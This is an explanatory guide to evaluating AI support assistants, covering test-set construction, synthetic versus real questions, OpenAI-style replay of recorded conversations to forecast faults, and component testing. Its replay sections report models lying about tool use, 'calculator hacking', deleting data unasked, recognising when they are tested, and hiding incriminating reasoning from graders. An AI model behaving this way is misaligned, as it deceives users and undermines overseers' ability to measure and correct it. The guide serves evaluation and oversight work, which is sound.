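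The cracked kettle case needs a counterpart for the same reason. The team could keep the customer's Portuguese message and change the delivery date to last year, so that the policy no longer allows a refund. An assistant that refunds everyone or refuses everyone would pass only one of the two cases. A third version might leave out the order number, and the assistant should then ask for it.

### Starting with 20 to 50 failures

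Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures "a great start" and advises teams not to wait until they have hundreds. It argues that early changes to an agent often have large effects, which small samples can detect. It suggests taking cases from the manual checks developers already do, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most.

This is good advice for building a system. If version A passes 6 of 30 such cases and version B passes 21, B has almost certainly fixed something. Reading 30 transcripts also takes only an afternoon, and the team will learn more from them than from the score.

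But a set like this makes any new version look better than it is, because the cases were chosen for version A's failures and some of those failures were bad luck. If A normally resolves a ticket in seven trials out of ten, the ticket can still enter the set after one unlucky trial, and A would probably pass it on a rerun. The team should run both A and B again on every case and compare those results, instead of assuming that A's score is zero.

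The set also can't show what version B has broken, because it has no tickets that A handled well. Its pass rate isn't an estimate of the pass rate in use either. Even 50 tickets drawn at random would be too few for many release criteria. At a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points, and a version with no failures in 50 cases could still have a failure rate of almost 6%. The retailer allows at most one wrong refund per 1,000 refund tickets. To support that with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 random refund tickets with no errors. Anthropic itself says that mature agents may need larger and harder tests, and warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage.

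### A first release without traffic

Version A was the invented retailer's first assistant, so before launch the retailer had no tickets addressed to one, but it had years of email between customers and staff. Records like these contain real problems in roughly their real proportions, with the original spelling mistakes. They are less reliable as a guide to what an assistant should do, because staff may have settled a question by phone or used knowledge they never wrote down. People may also write differently to a machine than to staff.

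A pilot would fill some of that gap. Staff could use the assistant first, then have it draft replies to real customers, with a person checking each draft before it goes out. Anthropic developed its coding tool Claude Code this way at first, using feedback from employees and outside users, and added formal tests later. Employees aren't typical customers, so a pilot limited to them will miss a lot.

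A team can also ask future users what questions they would put to the system. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this before launching a chatbot for a mathematics faculty at the Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches the faculty's web pages and answers from what it finds. They had an AI tool write questions from those pages, which is a common and inexpensive way to test such systems. They also surveyed students, asking what questions they had recently needed answered.

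| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Without a single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row covers three search configurations and, of the students' questions, only the 165 that a page could answer. The generator had written full sentences about everything on the site, while students typed things like "Timetable?". The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the gap, because the best configuration scored at least 82% in each of 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions.

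Kucia and Gawlik say that the generated questions would have led a team to choose the wrong search method. The method that scored highest on them, at 89.6%, found the right page for 52.7% of the students' questions, while a simpler method found it for 54.5%. That is a difference of three questions, so the two are effectively tied. The slower method therefore had no advantage to justify taking 2.7 seconds per query, when the fastest configuration did equally well in 0.33 seconds. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%.

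They recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before a launch. Their own questions came from a survey of only 89 students, and people may write less in a survey than when they need an answer, so even these questions may differ from live traffic. But the small effort is worth it to learn that half the questions have no answer on the website and that the chatbot needs a way to say so.

Synthetic questions can still be useful for comparing settings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that answer from retrieved documents on four datasets. When the researchers varied how much text the systems retrieved, synthetic and human-written questions ranked the settings in moderately to highly similar orders. The rankings generally agreed less when they varied the model that wrote the answers. The systems also scored higher on the synthetic questions, so a team shouldn't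 treat those scores as a forecast of performance in real use.

Experts can write the cases that neither records nor a generator will supply. To test how AI models handle news, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, take real questions with little tidying, ask experts for situations that ordinary users rarely raise, and generate synthetic questions to fill the remaining gaps. They warn that a set made only of polished expert questions would miss important failures. GitHub also supplemented production-like examples with synthetic and open data, and wrote cases around mistakes it had already seen.

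Public records of conversations are another substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, fed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to recent OpenAI models. The predicted misbehaviour rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, but the range that held 95% of the predictions extended to a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most closely tied to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, than for the others. The retailer's assistant is such an agent because it pays refunds. WildChat also can't show how many of the retailer's customers write about kettles.

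In a conversation, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so teams often have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On the retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The retailer would have to check simulated Portuguese customers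 against real ones before relying on them for that slice.

### Matching traffic that nobody may read

Some companies have plenty of traffic but can't let their testers see it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses for an AI assistant in its office software. Software inside the protected system labels each request on 21 features. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, such as purpose and formality, and ordinary code assigns the other four, such as length and language. Only the labels leave the protected system. A program then counts them, draws new combinations of labels with similar frequencies, and has a language model write a request to fit each combination.

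ProxyDrift also uses counts of which labels occur together, because drawing each feature separately would match the totals but could produce rarely requested combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. It links the features in a tree, joining those that depend on each other most, and draws each feature based on the one before it in the tree. When a combination is too rare for reliable counts, the program relies more on the overall frequencies.

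To compare a test set with production, Levit and colleagues calculate the distance d between the two distributions for each feature and compare it with chance:

alignment = 1 − d / (average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's proportions)

A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and a score of 0 means the test set is no closer than a random shuffle. The overall score is a weighted average over the features, with less weight for features that largely repeat one another.

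On requests to create Excel files, Microsoft's old hand-curated test set scored 0.284. About 1,000 synthetic descriptions scored 0.897 when the program drew each feature separately and 0.917 when it used the tree. Much of this advantage is built in, because the program drew the descriptions from the same production counts that the score uses. The old set's low score is more informative. It was a targeted set, which staff had assembled to cover the product's functions. On a five-point scale, the assistant's accuracy was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic set that matched production. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the accuracy scores. That's plausible, but they didn't measure accuracy on the real requests, and the synthetic ones might be harder for some other reason.

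A separate set of 450 synthetic queries tested whether labels stay the same when they are turned into text and that text is labelled again. The designers built the set to match production proportions and to include every value of every feature, even rare ones. These aims conflict slightly, because any value that occurs in fewer than one request in 450 has to be over-represented. An overall score from such a set would therefore need weights. For each of the 450 descriptions, a model wrote three new queries and the classifier labelled them. The average mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after the team merged, split and redefined confusing labels.

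The generated queries also looked fairly natural. Another language model, given a mix of 100 generated and 100 human queries, classified only 54% correctly, which is consistent with guessing. When its instructions listed telltale signs such as overly polished grammar, it reached 65%. A generator can match the proportions of formal and informal requests and still leave out the typos and unstated context that make real requests hard.

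### Old cases and overused cases

A representative set goes out of date as its population changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts from WildChat using a similarity score on which lower values mean a greater difference. Prompts from different periods had an average similarity of 0.54, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05. Small models trained on one group's prompts and tested on another's lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models trained on matching prompts. That result concerns training, and large general models may cope better, but the prompts clearly differ. If the invented retailer opened in Brazil, its Portuguese-language cases from Portugal could immediately become unrepresentative.

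The expected answers can also become outdated. If the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, some test cases will mark wrong refund decisions as correct. Commey suggests running the same automatic checks, such as whether a reply cites its source, in testing and in production. When the two sets of results diverge, something has changed in the product or its users, and the team can investigate before the next release.

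Overusing a test set makes its scores less reliable, even when the population it represents stays the same. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 200 cases, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 90%. If chance affected each result independently, the best prompt would score about 94%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the prompts would tend to pass and fail the same cases, but the winner's score would still be too high on average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. To correct for it, they freeze the shortlist of candidates and score it on separate cases, which they repeatedly split into one part for choosing a candidate and another for measuring the one chosen. In tests with eleven models, this method could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

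It is less clear how much harm reuse does in ordinary work. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites two reassuring findings. When researchers rebuilt well-known image benchmarks with fresh data, absolute scores shifted but models largely kept their relative progress. A study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions also found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly react to a clear new record on a single score, which reveals little about the individual cases.

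Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when developers see scores on several criteria, as a release team does when it reads results by language. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tried. Once the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the number of test cases needed grows with the square root of the number of versions. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

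They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw results by task, the winning submission lost first place on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. Each attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a team editing prompts by hand would make, but software that improves prompts automatically could make that many. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling such software only whether a change was accepted, and setting the statistical tests to allow for every possible sequence of acceptances and rejections.

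A simpler protection is to keep a final set of cases hidden from developers. The team freezes version B, runs it on the set once and records the result. If version B fails and the developers study the failures, those cases join the development set, and the repaired version needs new ones. Chrome for Developers recommends such a "final exam" for each release candidate, with 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large unseen pool. But it suggests filling the pool with inputs that a language model has invented or varied from a few samples. Draws from that pool would show whether the team had overfitted its usual tests, but they would miss the kinds of input the model fails to generate. The retailer receives 100,000 real tickets a month, so it would do better to draw from those.

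Replacing every question each round would make progress hard to follow, so Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of them and renew the rest as the subject changes. They don't publish the questions, and they lock the core before each run so that nobody can adjust it in response to a model's results. Microsoft generates new synthetic test data every week.

The invented retailer could replace 350 of its 1,000 development cases each quarter, or sooner if it enters a new country or changes its policy. Before each release, the team would draw the final set from the latest month's tickets. Because those tickets may be easier or harder than the previous batch, the team would run both version A and version B on them.

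## Replaying recorded conversations through the new version

Testing version B on a sample of real tickets is easy when each ticket is a single message. Later messages in a conversation are harder to reuse, because the customer wrote them in reply to version A. OpenAI's solution, Deployment Simulation, keeps a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues applied the method to releases in the GPT-5 series and compared its forecasts with how the models then behaved in ChatGPT.

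### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose the owner of the cracked kettle asks for a refund, version A asks for a photograph, and the customer answers that the kettle is already in the bin. A replay would keep those three messages and let version B write the fourth. The full method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
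2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any new fault to its list, freezes the grading instructions for every fault, and counts. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast of its rate in real use.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and reports how far off the forecasts were.

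Freezing the graders prevents a change in their instructions between steps 4 and 5 from looking like a change in the model, but it doesn't make them accurate. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, a poor score on hateful content turned out to come from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A frozen grader that counted these translations as violations would do so both before and after release, so the forecast could match the measured rate while both were wrong.

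The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. A model judge checked each reply for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of misleading behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. For the first three models, the team studied releases that had already happened. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Some of the work on the new forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after they were filed.

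### How close the forecasts came

Replay did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In the comparison described earlier, it predicted the correct direction for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts.

That comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any prompt, so the scores couldn't move in either direction. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the team analysed in hindsight, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the prompts were right 16 times.

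To measure how far a forecast was from the real rate, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a typical forecast for a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in faults per 100,000 replies:

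| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A model is calculator hacking when it uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model. Assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

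Williams and colleagues had registered exactly that assumption as their main opponent, and replay didn't beat it. For each fault, the registered score was:

loss = −[ r × log(f) + (1 − r) × log(1 − f) ]

Here f is the forecast rate and r is the real rate. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. The team averaged the loss over the 20 faults, which gives common faults far more influence than rare ones. Replay had the lower loss on 11 faults, but its average was slightly worse because its poor forecasts for made-up facts and calculator hacking raised the average more than its good forecast for lying about tools lowered it.

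The outcome also depended on a typo. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the typo eliminated replay's lead, which was already small enough that chance could explain it.

Of the 20 rates, eleven moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted eight of those more closely than assuming no change did. It did so for only three of the nine that moved less. A team that changes one line of a prompt may therefore learn little about such rates from a replay beyond what version A's record already shows, but a team that replaces the model has much more reason to run one.

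The audit in step 3 could be tested on just one real case, because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would find rarer misbehaviour.

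### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because users write different things to the new version. After a release, a team can separate these two causes by replaying both the old conversations used for the forecast and recent ones from live traffic through the new model.

forecast / real rate = (replay of old traffic / replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic / real rate)

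The first ratio compares replays of old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the shift in traffic. The second compares the model's real behaviour with its replayed behaviour on the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. Suppose version B pays the wrong refund 2 times per 1,000 on replayed old tickets, 3 times on replayed new ones, and 6 times in real use. The forecast from the old tickets is then too low by a factor of 3, which is 1.5 from the traffic multiplied by 2 from the environment. The two effects can also partly cancel, when one raises the error rate and the other lowers it.

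For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected it. Tools can also cause errors, because a web search may return something different a month later. People's requests seem to have changed little between neighbouring releases, but the paper warns against assuming the same for a version with new abilities.

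Comparing replays of both versions removes much of the problem if the environment distorts them equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a July release, compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with replays of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same kind of traffic. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk and released the model. As with an imperfect model judge, a distortion that affects one version more than the other won't cancel. A faulty browser tool, for example, would distort the results more for the version that browses more.

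OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with the model's real behaviour. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. A team that wants to complete step 5 has to keep the old test software working until the real results arrive.

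### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, and then the test no longer measures how it behaves with users. It might follow the rules because it expects to be graded, or be careless because it thinks nothing in a toy environment is real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

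To find out how recognisable replays are, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It took the following shares for tests:

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% |

Many of the traditional tests were recognizable as tests from their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for tests were mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

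A model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about one while it worked. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before replying. They found mentions of an alignment test in 26.8% of trials in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. In a real forecast, the new model continues its predecessor's conversations, so the earlier replies might look unusual to the new model. The realism also comes more from the users' messages than from the replay procedure. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations are also built from real traffic and don't have the problem of looking artificial. The invented retailer therefore has reason to keep the typos in its test tickets and avoid order numbers such as 12345.

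Later models may show more suspicion that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original conversations. Because the original conversations came from several models, we can't tell from these figures whether Astra detected something artificial in the replays or reasons about tests more often even in real work. Measuring Astra's rate on comparable real tasks would help distinguish the two. OpenAI found almost identical rates in replays and real use on a broader measure, which counted any reasoning about grading or monitoring.

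Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra still had 57% fewer flags when every task where either model showed awareness of a test was excluded, so suspicion that the models wrote down doesn't alone explain the improvement. Unwritten suspicion could still affect the results. Apollo Research tested Astra separately in artificial scenarios and found mentions of evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Because those rates were so high and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

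### Replaying work that uses tools

The retailer's assistant looks up orders and pays refunds, so a replay has to use a test copy of the system, not the live one. In that copy, the team has to restore the order record to what it was just before the reply that version B is replacing. Version A has already refunded the kettle, so if B is given today's record, it will refuse to pay and the grader will mark a sensible decision as wrong.

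Coding agents make this harder, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other services. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
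- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The simulator could also use the original conversation to reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. These failures matter because models often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly.

They tested the result on about 120,000 recorded coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, all with the complete code available. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given two endings to the same opening, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

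That is close to perfect by this measure, but another judge might detect things this one missed. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. In the later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figures were 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The simulator also has less to copy when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is likely when a team has changed the workflow a lot.

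A team with only a few tools may not need a language model to imitate them. The invented retailer's order lookup and refund tools are ordinary programs, and a test database restored to the right date would return exactly what the real one returned. Imitation is more useful for services the team can't copy, such as a courier's tracking page.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's traffic, and a new product has none. The WildChat collection is a rough substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations through three of the GPT-5 models, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

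Those are good results for a collection of mostly short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report that about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. Replaying the collection also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although that fault didn't exist when people wrote the messages. A replay can therefore reveal a fault that is new in the model being tested, if the old messages create a situation where it can occur.

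Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which makes some kinds of deception harder to judge. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without it.

A public collection also lets outsiders put the same questions to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model count the replies it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented conversations, the two rankings were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how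 a model would behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay covers only one reply. If version B asks the kettle's owner for the delivery date, the recording contains no answer, because version A never asked. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from version A, so if A wrongly promised a refund, B has to deal with a promise it might never have made. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but those were early experiments on general chat. Simulating several turns may matter more for refunds, since a refund that takes four messages to settle could easily go wrong in the third.

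Replayed conversations also don't show how users adapt to the new version over time. If B handles two orders in one ticket, customers will gradually learn to send such tickets, but last month's sample contains only the few who tried it with A. A new product, a change in privacy rules or a seasonal rush can also make future traffic differ from the sample. The forecasts don't cover the traffic that OpenAI excluded, such as conversations with attached files.

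OpenAI doesn't expect its replay experiments to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe risks. The stratified sampling described earlier could help measure rarer failures, but not those that no recorded message would provoke.

The method also depends on what the graders can see. Some of OpenAI's categories concern what a model intended, and for these the graders read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of Astra's measured improvement on the replayed coding tasks could therefore come from graders seeing less evidence of bad behavior, not from better behavior. A wrong refund is easier to grade because graders can check the payment record without knowing what the model intended.

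### A replay for a smaller team

OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of conversations because most of its faults occur fewer than once per 1,000 replies. The retailer mainly wants to know whether version B resolves more tickets. About nine in ten tickets are resolved, so a thousand replays would give a useful estimate.

Before judging B, the team should replay version A on A's own tickets. Suppose staff have checked a sample of these and found that A resolved 88% correctly, but the replayed A resolves only 81%. A hasn't changed, so if the gap is larger than chance would explain, the test environment is causing it. Perhaps the order records already show the refunds from the first time. The team should fix the environment, then replay both versions on the same tickets and compare the two replays.

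Privacy takes more thought than the software. OpenAI left out users who hadn't allowed such use of their data, automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the tests, and published only aggregate results. WildChat's contributors had explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. The retailer would have to find out what its customers have agreed to and whether that covers a new supplier. If version B uses another company's model, a replay sends old messages to a company those customers have never dealt with.

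Removing personal details can also break the test. If a program deletes every order number, the assistant can't look up any orders. The program should instead replace each number with an invented one and make the same replacement in the order record.

Finally, before version B goes live, the team should write down the rates it expects and the dates on which it will check them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues chose days 7 to 21 after release. The retailer could have staff grade a random sample of B's real tickets from the same period after its release, using the same rules as for the replay. If B was expected to resolve 91% of tickets but resolves 84%, replaying those new tickets will help the team find out whether the customers or the test environment changed.

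## Testing the parts separately and the workflow as a whole

Suppose a replay shows that the invented retailer's version B fails one ticket in ten. The team can use that figure to decide whether to release B, but not to repair it, because the fault could be in classifying the request, retrieving policy passages, drafting the reply or paying the refund. The team needs component tests to locate the fault.

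When developers rely on end-to-end tests alone, they see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why, according to two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman, in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026). In *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary software engineering long ago settled on using both unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together.

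Component tests also take less work. To test the retriever on 1,000 tickets, the retailer needs a program that compares the search results with passages that staff have marked as necessary. Nobody has to generate or grade a reply. If the policy hasn't changed, the team can reuse the same marks for version C, whereas each new version produces new replies that somebody has to grade.

### Multiplying the steps' pass rates

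Suppose component tests give these pass rates for the invented assistant: 98% for classifying the request, 96% for retrieving the right passages, 97% for drafting the reply and 99% for carrying out the refund or other action. If errors in different steps are independent and any error ruins the ticket, the overall rate is the product:

0.98 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.903

So the workflow resolves about 90% of tickets although no step is below 96%.

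Errors are rarely independent, because a ticket that confuses one step tends to confuse others. If all the errors fell on the same tickets, the workflow would resolve 96%, the pass rate of its weakest step. If no ticket had more than one error, the failures would add up to 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10%, and the workflow would resolve 90%. Overlapping errors can therefore raise the result here by almost six points above the product of the pass rates, but errors on separate tickets can lower it by only 0.3 points. The range of possible results is wider when the steps are less reliable. Two steps at 80% have a product of 64%, but together they could succeed anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time.

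Later steps can also repair earlier errors. If the drafting step detects that the passages don't cover the question and searches again, it might correct half of the retriever's failures. Retrieval would then be effectively 98% reliable, and the product would rise to 92.2%.

For the result to fall far below 90%, the steps have to do worse inside the workflow than they did in their own tests. The version of the product rule that always holds uses conditional rates:

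P(all correct) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1 correct) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2 correct) × P(step 4, given 1, 2 and 3 correct)

Suppose the drafting step passed 97% of its tests on passages that staff had picked and tidied. The real retriever delivers the right passage, but among four irrelevant ones and sometimes cut off mid-sentence. If the drafting step handles only 90% of these inputs correctly, the product falls to 84%, even though every component passed its own test at the rate the team expected.

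Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give an imaginary example with higher stakes. An employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to someone in crisis. The result is a formal report about ordinary stress. A test of the language model alone would miss the problem, because the reply suits the input the model received. Neumann and Singh argue that components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects, and that the companies supplying them often can't see beyond their own part.

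### What gets lost between steps

*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy workflows lose when one stage hands its output to the next. It reports losses of up to 40.5 percentage points with the model, stages, prompts and output budget held fixed. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell because a later stage no longer had the original problem. Replacing the missing problem with filler text recovered none of the loss, so extra length alone did not help. Changing the wording of one stage's instruction moved the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points.

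The recommended repair is to repeat the original problem to the stage after the lossy handover. If a stage must list the quantities in a problem, its instruction should also require it to keep the relationships between them. The retailer could easily lose one on a two-order ticket. A summary that reads "two orders, €40 and €25, one damaged item" has the right amounts but omits which order was damaged, and the drafting step can't work that out unless it also gets the customer's message. A stronger rule, which predicted which stage would suffer most, failed a preregistered test, so teams have to measure their own handovers.

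Checking only the format of a handover can miss a drop in the workflow's success. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 cases based on US consumer-finance complaints through three stages, which made a decision, audited it and handled escalations. Each case appeared once with clean evidence and once each with compressed, incomplete and contradictory evidence. Success was lower with the damaged evidence in all nine comparisons, one for each kind of damage at each stage. The share of outputs in the required format tended to rise, so an automatic check that the fields were present would have shown a slight improvement while the workflow got worse.

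When the evidence was damaged, the audit stage flagged the damage in every correctly formatted output it produced, but the escalation stage recovered none of those cases. A team that adds a checking step should therefore test whether its warnings lead to anything useful. The study used one model and a single run, and success depended partly on a judgement in the model's own output. Some of the measured decline could be appropriate caution about poor evidence.

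### Finding the step that costs the most

To find out where version B loses tickets, the team can feed one step correct inputs and count how many more tickets the whole workflow resolves. Suppose staff prepare correct intermediate results for 500 development tickets. The team runs B as built, then repeats the run with correct inputs entering one step later each time:

| What staff supply | Tickets resolved, out of 500 | Gain over the previous run |
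|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 445 | |
| The correct category, to the retriever | 448 | 3 |
| The correct passages, to the drafting step | 474 | 26 |
| The correct reply and decision, to the payment step | 494 | 20 |

The last six failures come from the payment step. Retrieval causes the most failures, so the team should look there first. The gain of three from correct categories might be due to chance, since B's results vary between runs. Running the unaltered version twice would show how much they vary. The 26 tickets are also an upper limit, because no real retriever will be perfect.

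This arithmetic depends on the order of the runs when a ticket has two faults. If the retriever finds the wrong passage and the drafting step also misreads the delivery date, the ticket still fails when given the right passage, and the table counts it against the drafting step alone. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), an early work on troubleshooting systems built from several machine-learning components, calls this kind of mutual influence entanglement. It recommends checking how fixing a component affects individual inputs as well as overall quality. For the retailer, that means reading the tickets that changed and trying some corrections together as well as separately.

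Once the team knows how much a step's errors affect the final result, it can test whether the step is needed by removing it or replacing it with something simpler. If B still resolves 444 tickets without its classifier, the classifier is adding delay for almost no benefit. Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If the prompt contains a summary of the returns policy, B may still work when either the summary or the retriever is removed, but removing both would leave it with no policy.

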